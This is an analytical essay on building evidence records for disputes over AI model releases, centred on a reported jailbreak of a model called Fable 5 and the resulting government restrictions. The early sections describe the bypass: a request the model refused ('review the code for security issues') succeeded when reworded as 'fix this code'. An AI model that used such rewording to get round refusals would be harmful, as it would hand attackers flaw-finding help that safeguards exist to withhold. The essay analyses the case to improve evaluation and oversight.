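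| It gives attackers more than available tools do | Weaker models can do the same | Other models match Fable 5 on hard flaws as well as easy ones, about as reliably | Yes, against the claim, but from Anthropic |
| It covers many offensive tasks | It unlocks one kind of routine request | The method fails on most other tasks that the safeguards block | Partial: descriptions only |
| Attackers could obtain it | Few would have found it without Amazon's report | Skilled testers who have not seen the report fail to find it in a fixed time | Partial: the key wording is public |
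| A fix was possible in time | A fix would come too late or disable useful work | Simple variations defeat the fix, or an attack comes first | Yes, but only afterwards and from Anthropic |
| A narrower measure would have sufficed | Hostile users would still have got through | Such a user reaches the models despite the narrower measure | Indirect: later decisions only |

Few dispute that the method worked. Moussouris writes for Luta Security that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Anthropic calls it one, against its own interest, but places it in a "safety margin" of probably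 harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. According to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of reporting by WIRED, officials said the National Security Agency had also found ways to disable the safeguards. If so, those methods need their own entries, because evidence about Amazon's method may not apply to them.

Anthropic's model comparison is the main public evidence on whether the method gave attackers anything new. The company reports that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model tested could produce the same demonstration. The eight that Anthropic names are Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, plus GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.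 Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's Claude models, so its success suggests that the demonstration was easy.

But the comparison gives no success rates, so "could" describes both a model that succeeds once in fifty tries and one that succeeds every time. The choice of flaws is a larger problem. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers tested known flaws and ones they had planted, and found no new ones in real software. Models may have read about known flaws during training. If Amazon tried the method only on easy material, other models would match Fable 5 whether or not the same request could also release Mythos's rarer skills. A better test would ask the June version of Fable 5 to "fix this code" when the code contains flaws that other models cannot find.

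The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Amazon's own. Because Amazon raised the alarm, its confirmation would strengthen Anthropic's case considerably, but a second-hand report is not enough to settle the claim.

Whether the method covers many tasks depends on how one counts them. It worked on several flaws, and nothing in the wording ties it to one program. But the only offensive uses that Anthropic and Moussouris describe are finding flaws and demonstrating one of them, and neither describes it producing malware or breaking into a system. Kahn adds that it did not unlock Mythos's most worrying skill, chaining several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

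Attackers could easily have typed the same words, since programmers often ask models to fix code, but they would have needed more skill to recognize that the answer revealed a usable flaw. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used Amazon's method. Confirming that suspicion would show that attackers could obtain the method. Confirming the separate suspicion that such a group had accessed Mythos would not, because the group could have gained access by another route.

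The dispute over a fix combines three questions about whether Anthropic could block the method, how soon it could do so, and how much the block would hinder defenders. If the company's figure is right, its classifier can block the specific technique, but the figure doesn't cover variations on it. The work took up to 18 days, and nobody has said publicly how many days would have been too many. Requests that are blocked on Fable 5 now go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this hurts organizations that will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers keep using other models.

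Lutnick's partial restoration of Mythos 5 on 26 June shows that a narrower restriction, one that exempted approved users, was workable two weeks after the shutdown. It may also have been workable on 12 June, but that depends on which safeguards had changed in between.

### A draft severity scale for jailbreaks

Neither side could point to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria, and Amazon's finding scores differently on each:

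| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond their existing tools | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several flaws, but few kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | A simple request, followed by manual work |
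| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, since the request is so ordinary |

In a more detailed draft, Anthropic adds the scores to give a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to find the technique is.

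This rule is reasonable because a technique that gives attackers nothing new adds little risk. But under it, Amazon's finding would start at the bottom of the scale because of Anthropic's own unpublished tests. Anthropic drafted the scale after the shutdown, and its partners include other firms that sell AI models, so the scale is not a neutral way to judge the June decision. Applying it to future findings is fairer, provided someone other than the developer measures the capability gain.

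Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have scored highly, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. A record therefore has to date each comparison and name the tools used. A weakness of the scale is that, as freely available models improve, a jailbreak can unlock increasingly dangerous help and still count as no gain. Officials who judge models by their absolute ability would not accept that result.

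### Signs of a badly framed decision

A question is loaded if answering it requires one side to concede a disputed claim. David Sacks, a White House adviser quoted by The Next Web (2026), said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. This wording assumes the finding was serious enough to require one or the other. Anthropic's question, whether a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified a recall, assumes it was not. A fairer question is what Amazon's method lets an attacker do, and which response that justifies.

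Sacks's account also leaves out the options of keeping Fable 5 online during a repair and treating the two models separately. If a party later adopts an omitted option, as Lutnick did when he eased the block on Mythos 5 alone, that suggests the account should have included it.

A change in a threshold is harder to prove if the original was not written down. According to press accounts, officials at first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Lutnick then lifted the controls on a model whose new classifier, by Anthropic's account, still misses a small fraction of attempts at one known bypass method. Either officials relaxed their demand or the press overstated it. A threshold written down on 12 June would show which happened. Anthropic has a better record on this point because it said when it released Fable 5 that it expected narrow jailbreaks.

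Vague claims let both sides say they were right. When a pseudonymous researcher, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. In its 30 June post, Anthropic used a broader definition that covers any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including minor jailbreaks. Amazon's finding is a jailbreak under the later definition but probably not under the spokesperson's. Moussouris's statement that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" is also vague, because she can accept that the classifier works and still say the fix is not meaningful. A testable version would state how many harmless coding requests a fix may block before it does defenders more harm than good.

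## Collecting, tracing and labelling the evidence

On 15 June 2026, three days after the shutdown, the Cloud Security Alliance published its claim-by-claim record of the Fable 5 dispute. The record uses three status labels for claims and three tiers for sources. It also notes conflicts of interest and discloses the use of AI assistance. It was written before several of the main documents came out. The record is a good example of the information readers need to check a disputed claim, though it contains mistakes that any compiler could make.

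### Following a claim to its origin

To trace a claim, a compiler copies its exact wording, finds out where the writer got it, and repeats the search in that source. If the trail stops early, at an unnamed official or a dead link, the record should show where. Each step needs its own line with the author, the date and any change in wording, because several small rewrites can together change what a claim means.

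In the second half of June, while both models were still offline, several articles announced that Fable 5 was back. One was *AI Regulation News Today* (2026), a brief from the Michigan technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. It dated the return to about 18 June, attributed the news to Anthropic, and described new identity checks and blocks on some nationalities. A verification box in the brief noted that the link to Anthropic's announcement was broken. The box named The Register and WIRED as corroboration for how the jailbreak worked and what the government had demanded, but nobody had corroborated the return.

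On 22 June the site retracted the story. Tech Jacks Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own status page still listed both models as suspended. Two days later, the consultant Vatsal Shah repeated the story as breaking news in *Claude Fable 5 Restored* (2026) and credited Tech Jacks. Shah added that Anthropic now checked users' passport status and that the safety check took 150 milliseconds. Neither claim is in the Tech Jacks brief, and the extra detail made the false story look better researched.

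The error may have begun as a forecast. Edaily, a Korean news site, reported that Anthropic held a press conference in Seoul on 17 June. Android Authority reported that Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's head of international business, said there that the company was "very confident" the models would return within days. Someone could easily have repeated this as news that the models were back, although no published evidence connects the two. The actual return is much better documented. Anthropic announced it on 30 June, and Bove independently reported on 1 July that access was back.

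Tech Jacks posted its withdrawal notice at the address of the original article. This is good practice, but it meant that earlier citations of that address as proof of the return now led readers to a denial of it. A compiler should therefore save a copy of each source on the day they read it, and cite both the copy and the address.

### Dates, interests and labels

A record should give at least three dates for each source: when the event happened, when the source described it, and when the compiler read it. It should also give its own date. A reader who knows that the Alliance finished on 15 June also knows that its compilers could not have used the text of Lutnick's letter, the House members' questions or Anthropic's later tests. Without that date, a reader might mistake these omissions for carelessness or bias.

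Conflict notes are most useful when they state the direction of an interest as well as its existence. Amazon had interests in both directions. It stood to lose from a shutdown because it is a large investor in Anthropic, but it also develops competing models. If a note read only "Amazon has a financial interest", readers would have to guess which way to adjust. An interest can also make a statement more believable when the statement goes against it. Anthropic's admission that its new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests could reduce its sales, so the admission needs less corroboration than the company's claim that the classifier works.

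The Alliance was right to keep source tiers separate from status labels. A tier describes a source, and a label describes how well all the evidence supports one claim. A good source for one claim can be a poor source for another. For example, Anthropic's post of 30 June is first-hand evidence of what the company promised the government, but second-hand evidence of what government researchers thought of its safeguards.

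Labels need written rules, or two compilers will use the same word differently. One workable set, applied to the Fable 5 dispute, is:

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Others can inspect first-hand evidence, or parties with opposed interests agree | Amazon's method got past some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| Contested | Each side has evidence with its own source trail | Amazon's method gave attackers nothing new |
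| Unverified | The trail stops at a source that outsiders cannot inspect | A China-linked group had accessed Mythos |

The rule for "contested" requires evidence on each side because otherwise a party could downgrade any claim just by denying it. An "unverified" label should include a short note on whether anyone has looked for the original source, because a failed search of the obvious places is more informative than no search.

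Each label must also apply to only one claim. Tech Jacks labelled its June brief as a vendor's claim with partial verification, but that label covered the whole article. The article combined a fairly well-supported account of the jailbreak with an unsupported account of the return, which the headline presented as fact. With a separate label for each account, readers could have seen which one lacked support.

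Even a correctly attributed statement can mislead if the compiler copies too little of it. The Alliance's record includes Anthropic's complaint of 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. A reader who saw only the complaint could wrongly conclude that the company had nothing to examine. The same entry should therefore include Anthropic's statement from that day that it had "reviewed a demonstration" of the technique.

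### Why counting sources misleads

Ten articles that repeat one report contain little more evidence than the report itself. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much a second report should add. Write the chance that a claim is true as odds, the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the report would be to appear if the claim were true than if it were false:

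new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a compiler gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A report then appears that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 1/4 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. If a second report of the same strength comes from someone who learned of the claim's subject independently, the odds rise to 1 × 4 = 4, or 80%.

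Now suppose the second writer copied the first. Once the first report existed, the copy was equally likely to appear whether the claim was true or false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 50%. A reader who treated ten such reports as independent would multiply the odds by 4 ten times and arrive at a probability above 99.999%, when the correct probability is still 50%.

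Real cases often fall between full independence and simple copying. If the second reporter copied the story but also called an official who partly confirmed it, the second report might double the odds, raising the probability to about 67%. Compilers rarely know exactly how much a report should change the odds. They can calculate the probability twice, once as if the sources were independent and once as if they shared an origin, and see whether the decision changes. If officials would restrict a model at 50% as readily as at 80%, the compilers don't need to settle how independent the sources are.

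Checking whether reports share a source matters most when the sources are anonymous. Axios and Reuters each quoted someone close to Anthropic on whether the government had approved Fable 5's release. Readers cannot tell whether the two outlets spoke to the same person, so it is safer to count them as one source until a reporter says otherwise.

References 3 and 10 in the Alliance's reference list are the same article, so anyone who counts references counts that article twice. The record also cites some reporting through outlets that had summarized it. If the original story is cited too, it can be counted twice without anyone noticing. A compiler can prevent both errors by giving each source a single number and adding a field for where its information came from, so that sources with the same origin count as one group.

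### How the government's praise of the safeguards reached readers

The praise from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, first appeared in Anthropic's post of 30 June, and press coverage then changed its wording. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quoted Anthropic's words "extraordinarily strong" and attributed them to CAISI's researchers. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, in CyberScoop, gave a higher success rate for the new classifier than Anthropic had.

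| Source | What readers learn | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CAISI's researchers agree that the old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | Nothing: this is the origin, in Anthropic's words |
| Infosecurity Magazine | According to Anthropic, the researchers described the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong" | A paraphrase looks like a quotation, and the old safeguards are missing |
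| Johnson | CAISI stress-tested the new safeguards, which block Amazon's technique "99.9%" of the time | Anthropic's figure was "over 99%" |

Both outlets made clear that they were reporting an Anthropic post, so neither invented a government statement. But the changes matter, because readers who aren't told that CAISI also tested the old safeguards miss the part of its opinion that bears on Lutnick's decision. The exact block rate matters too, because a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts could miss almost 1 in 100, whereas one that blocks 99.9% misses 1 in 1,000.

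The next step is to look for a statement by CAISI itself. In early December 2026, the CAISI news list on the website of NIST, its parent agency, included assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but had no item on Fable 5's safeguards. The list contains short notices under one heading, so a statement could exist elsewhere. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that the office has a new name, which anyone searching for a statement also needs to know.

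CAISI may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to its opinion. Gizmodo, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. On 30 June, the day of Anthropic's post, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking that publication resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI was publishing at least some results again by July, when it and its British counterpart released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. The reported order is therefore a better explanation for silence in June than for silence in the autumn.

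The nearest thing to direct government confirmation is a post on X by Lutnick, quoted by Johnson, which says his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This supports the claim that someone in the department examined the model, but Lutnick did not mention CAISI or describe the safeguards as strong. A careful record would split the sentence in Anthropic's post into three claims. The claim that Anthropic reported CAISI's agreement is established. The claim that CAISI tested both versions is plausible but rests on Anthropic's word. The claim that CAISI's researchers think the safeguards are extraordinarily strong is unverified, and one paragraph from CAISI would be enough to change that label.

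### What to record about a test

A test result is evidence about the system that the tester actually ran, which may not be the system the decision concerns. Six details let a reader judge the difference: the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, who ran the test, and what failed. Anthropic's figure for its new classifier is the best-known test result in the dispute, and its post of 30 June supplies only some of them:

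| Detail | What Anthropic published about the "over 99%" figure |
|---|---|
| Model version | Fable 5, with no version number for the model or the classifier |
| Safeguards in place | The new classifier, among other safety mechanisms |
| Prompts and tools | The technique in Amazon's report, but no list of test prompts |
| Number of attempts | No figure |
| Who ran the test | Not stated for this figure, though CAISI also tested the safeguards |
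| What failed | A very small fraction of cases, in which Anthropic says the answers would not help an attacker |

The number of attempts alone could change how much weight a success rate deserves. A rate of 99.5% could mean 1 failure in 200 attempts or 50 in 10,000. The larger test is much stronger evidence, and its 50 failures might reveal a pattern that a single failure cannot.

A model's name may not identify its version, because developers reuse names. The security company F5, which publishes monthly scores for AI models, says that its score of 98.01 for "claude-fable-5" belongs to the revised model. The model that Amazon tested in June had the same name. Anyone who compares June and July results under that name may be comparing two different sets of safeguards.

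Sometimes a tester does not know which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to the weaker Opus 4.8. Evaluators who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find out which model's answers they were scoring, because it recorded the switch in a separate entry. Evaluators who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal instead, unless they chose to retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

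These choices can change a score without any change in the model. Suppose that the safeguards flag 10 of 100 tasks, Fable 5 solves 72 of the other 90, and Opus 4.8 solves 6 of the flagged 10. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures reports 72%, which describes what a customer gets from Fable 5 alone. Letting Opus 4.8 answer the flagged tasks gives 78%, which describes what a customer gets from the whole service. Dropping the flagged tasks gives 80%, which describes how well Fable 5 does on the tasks it may attempt. All three scores are reasonable measures, but readers are likely to make false comparisons if a record doesn't specify which one it gives.

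Testers also switch safeguards off on purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). These results are good evidence about a model's underlying abilities, which US officials said worried them about Mythos, but poor evidence about what an ordinary user of Fable 5 could obtain.

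Outsiders often cannot fill these gaps by repeating the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets, or settings that the public service does not offer. Simula adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about some matters, including whether test questions might have appeared in the training data.

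Under "what failed", the log should include problems with the test as well as the model, including crashed runs, abandoned methods and unsuccessful prompts. If a team tried forty techniques and only one worked, readers need to know about the other thirty-nine to judge how easily an attacker would have found the successful one.

### How much of this information developers publish

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public database they built to measure how often reported AI test results include the details needed to interpret them. They selected 52 of 748 candidate papers on evaluation and drew 730 recommendations from those 52. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what those groups need to know before relying on a score. The database combines existing benchmark descriptions, test-run records and model catalogues, and covers 5,816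 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

Each score in the database has a path that shows what the test measured. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can follow the path to a particular benchmark, MATH-500, then to its advanced questions and the scoring rule. The software also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". This matching is necessary, but it can combine scores from different versions, because "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version and "gpt-4" may mean whichever version OpenAI was offering at the time.

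The system then checks each entry in four ways:

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting |
| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the benchmark? | The median benchmark has 10.7% of the expected information |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party did |
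| Comparability | Do scores from different organizations agree? | In 94 of 181 comparable groups, they differ by more than 5% |

For most tests, the basic settings are only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which act over many steps, they also include the test plan and the limits on the agent's work. None of the agent results included either of these two. This is a serious gap for release decisions, because an agent with more time and more tries may succeed at an attack that a tightly limited one cannot finish.

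Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Safety tests did better on one measure, in that only 0.8% had results from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% of agent tests.

A setting may be missing from the database because nobody published it, or because the software did not collect it from the technical report where it appeared. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record, but their figures cannot fully separate the two causes. The 5% threshold for disagreement does not account for chance. On a benchmark of 100 questions, two fair tests can differ by more than that because of a handful of answers. These problems are less likely to explain the finding that most scores are reported by only one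 party, which means that readers usually have no second result to compare.

Reuel and colleagues show readers what is missing but give no grades or pass marks. The version for policymakers reports a missing setting as a sentence, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." An evidence record could do the same, since an official is more likely to notice that sentence than an empty cell. The paper also gives two totals for the number of results, 101,843 and 101,955, and two for the number of people interviewed, 10 and 12, which shows why a source trail should point to an exact passage.

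### Showing which system a tester used

A file hash is a stronger identifier than a written version number, which depends on someone typing it correctly and honestly. The hash is a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different code, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

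On the day of its test, Northgate, the invented developer of Heron 1.0, could hash the model's weights, the safeguard settings, the test prompts and the full log, then put the four codes in the public record. The files would stay in the restricted annex. A reviewer who later receives them recalculates the codes. If all four match, the reviewer has the same files that Northgate had when it published the codes. If Northgate has since changed the safeguards, the settings file will no longer match.

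The government and Anthropic could also use hashes to check easily whether they received the same report from Amazon. Each could hash its copy and publish the code, which reveals nothing about the contents. Matching codes would show that the copies are identical. Different codes would be less conclusive, because even a corrected typing error or a new date inside the file changes the hash. A cleared reviewer would then have to compare the two copies.

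Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but they cannot show that the log is complete, since Northgate could delete its failures from the log before hashing it. Hashes also don't help a customer who uses a model over the internet, because the customer never receives the weights and cannot tell whether the company is running the files it hashed.

Attestation addresses this last problem. Some server chips can produce a signed report on the software they have loaded. It works roughly as follows:

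1. The tester sends the server a random number.
2. The chip hashes the software and model files on the server.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's published certificate, and checks that the random number is the right one, which rules out an old report.
5. The tester compares the hash with the one in the evidence record.

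If everything matches, the tester has good evidence that the server was running the recorded system at that moment. The tester still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. The attestation covers only what the chip measured. AI companies often run the model on one machine and its classifiers on another, so both machines need to produce attestations. An attestation from a server running Fable 5 would not show that a router elsewhere had sent a flagged question to Opus 4.8. The company would have to include the router in the measured system, or attach a signed note of the model's identity to each answer.

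Few developers will soon do all of this for every test. A reasonable minimum is to hash the prompts, settings and logs, which takes seconds, and have a named engineer sign a statement of which model produced the answers. The signature is weaker evidence than a chip's report, but it makes the engineer accountable if the statement is false.

### Compiling records with AI

Tracing hundreds of claims by hand is slow, which is one reason the Alliance and others use AI for part of the work. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which wants to make such investigations routine, argues that they mostly need diligence, an open mind and many hours of background work, and seldom depend on brilliant insight. AI is well suited to the background work.

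FLF divides the work into three layers. Ingestion organizes a messy collection of sources enough to reason about them. Structure records how the claims and sources relate, including who said what, when, and on what grounds. Assessment means deciding what to believe or what to investigate next. Keeping the layers separate helps in a dispute. Anthropic and the Commerce Department could disagree about every status label, since those are part of assessment, and still use the same source trails from the two layers below.

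In 2026 FLF ran a competition for the best ways of building such records with AI, with about $200,000 in prizes and entries due by 19 July. It chose three test cases that are difficult in different ways. The origin of COVID-19 is bitterly disputed, and there is a vast amount of evidence. Whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole is a question physicists regard as closed, so the challenge is to identify the assumptions behind their confidence. The health effects of eggs are an everyday topic, and much of the work is deciding what to ask.

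The debate over COVID-19's origin shows how much a good record might help. In early 2024, two well-prepared debaters argued the question for more than 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided in favour of an animal origin. Yet six probability calculations from the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Multiplying odds can easily produce such gaps, because if two analysts disagree by a factor of 14 on each of 20 pieces of evidence, their final answers differ by about that much. Rootclaim, the company whose founder lost, thinks the format favoured whoever had memorized more. A written record would reduce that advantage, because both sides could consult it.

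FLF's *Judging Criteria* test whether an entry stays faithful to the evidence without hiding uncertainty, and whether readers can see which evidence the conclusion depends on. Entries must also resist sources designed to mislead. Judges compare each entry with what an ordinary AI research tool produces on the same question, and try the method themselves instead of relying on the description. These are sensible tests for any record made with AI, including one that a developer or government commissions.

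AI is most clearly useful for repetitive checks. It can help find copies of a single report by searching for passages that several articles share. It can also compare every quotation with the saved source, flag any that do not match, and repeat the comparison whenever a source changes. A similar process produced the benchmark descriptions in Reuel and colleagues' database. Software collects text from papers and data repositories, a language model turns it into a standard form, and a further step checks the result for factual consistency. These descriptions cover 211 of the database's 635 benchmarks, far more than most teams would write by hand.

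The risks are greatest where a summary has to preserve small distinctions. A language model can drop "according to Anthropic", turn a paraphrase into a quotation or round "over 99%" up to 99.9%, as people also do. It may cite a page that it has not opened. It can also give too much weight to detail. Shah's false account of Fable 5's return included a diagram of the new system and a figure for the delay it caused, while the withdrawal notice that refuted the story was a few short paragraphs. A tool that judges sources by how much they explain would have ranked the false account above the notice.

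Using a second AI to check the first helps less than it seems if both make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 5% of entries wrong and an independent checker catches four in five of those errors. Only 1% of entries are then still wrong. But if half the errors come from a weakness the checker shares, and it misses all of those while catching four in five of the rest, 3% of entries are still wrong. A checker that uses a different method, such as an exact text search for each quotation, shares fewer weaknesses with the model that wrote the entry.

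The Alliance's disclosure of AI assistance is useful because readers then know to check the record more carefully. Such disclosures are more useful when they state for each entry whether a model drafted it, which model did, and whether a person opened the original source. A compiler with little time can then concentrate on checking the claims that would change the decision, and leave the other model-drafted entries marked as unchecked.

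## Weighing the evidence and stating uncertainty

A decision-maker who receives a set of labelled claims still has to combine them into one conclusion. In the Fable 5 dispute, two officials could agree that Amazon's method worked and that its value to attackers was contested, but disagree about the shutdown. One might restrict the model until someone settled the contested claim, while the other might leave it online. A record therefore needs to state a method for combining claims, which the decision-maker should choose, like a threshold, before seeing the labels.

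### Ways of combining claims

| Method | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on each claim | The compiler labels every claim and stops there | Each side can check every label | The decision-maker combines the claims, often without writing down how |
| Weakest-link rule | The conclusion gets the label of the least supported claim it needs | A serious gap stays visible | Many small doubts count as only one |
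| Probability model | The compiler gives each claim a probability and calculates the result | Readers can see how doubts add up | Guesses can look like measurements |
| Written judgement | A named person explains what they conclude and why | It can cover things that no formula includes | Others cannot easily repeat it |

If someone thinks the shutdown was justified only if Amazon's method gave attackers something new, the weakest-link rule requires them to call the whole case contested, however well established the other claims are.

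Averaging confidence across claims produces a single score, but it can also overstate the chance that all the claims are true. Suppose that five claims must all be true for Northgate's Heron 1.0 to be safe enough to release. Northgate is 98% confident in four of them but only 20% confident in the fifth, that nobody can steal the model's weights. The average is 82%, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.98⁴ × 0.2, or about 18%. Mukundan and colleagues expect anyone who builds a composite score to justify its weighting, but no weighting solves this problem, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, which here is 20%.

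Small doubts add up even when no single claim is weak. If Northgate is 90% confident in each of five independent claims, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The weakest-link rule would give 90%, which is much too high.

The 59% figure assumes that the five claims are independent. If one underlying mistake would make all five false, the chance that they are all true could be as high as 90%. If no two of them could be false at once, it would be 50%. A compiler who doesn't know how the claims are related can therefore say only that the probability is between 50% and 90%. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every probability in such a range. A release board that requires 95% confidence can refuse at once, but one that would accept 75% first has to find out how the claims are related.

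When a goal needs only one of its claims to be true, rather than all of them, it can be more likely to hold than any single claim. If Heron has two independent safeguards and each has a 90% chance of stopping an attack, the chance that both fail is only 1%. A claim tree should therefore mark whether a goal needs all its branches or just one.

Few claims in a release dispute come with statistics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to extract imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments, and that this is unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reason to calculate with rough numbers, provided the compiler shows the range. The methods work best together. The compiler labels each claim, marks those the conclusion requires, and calculates a range where possible. A named person then writes the judgement and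 explains any departure from the calculation.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability model can also be wrong as a whole. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, they give the chance on the assumption that their own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption:

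P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the experts' report. Suppose that the report gives a risk of one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in ten thousand if it did. Then:

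P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

The result is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk. About 99% of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the experts' calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely reduce the total. A second, independent argument would help much more. If it also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both arguments failed would be one in a million. The contribution from flaws would then fall to one in ten billion, assuming the risk if both failed was still one in ten thousand.

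Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by looking separately at its theory, the model that applies the theory, and the calculations. All three have failed in important cases. Lord Kelvin's theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about, so he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

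One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that a paper has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe seldom means that the bridge will fall, but Ord and colleagues admit that for the most extreme risks we have very little idea what this number should be. Their formula is therefore better for showing how much confidence a tiny risk estimate requires than for measuring the actual risk.

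Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who worked on the collider reports discussed below, objected that he could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error "to everything". According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord replied that the method was meant only for experiments that threaten humanity's existence. This reply is incomplete because someone can invent a story in which almost any act ends the world. A better answer, given in the paper, is that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the Earth, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. The correction should apply where there is a specific route to harm.

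Excessive doubt also produces absurd results. In *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone unwilling to be more than 99% sure that each is false would calculate only a 37% chance of a sunrise. For ordinary risks, a small allowance for a flawed argument hardly changes the estimate. If a developer estimates a 10% chance that attackers will bypass a safeguard, the allowance might raise it to 10.001%.

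### The collider safety reports

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, shows how experts can build up independent arguments and how hard it is to find independent people to check them. Critics feared that its collisions could create a microscopic black hole that would grow and consume the Earth.

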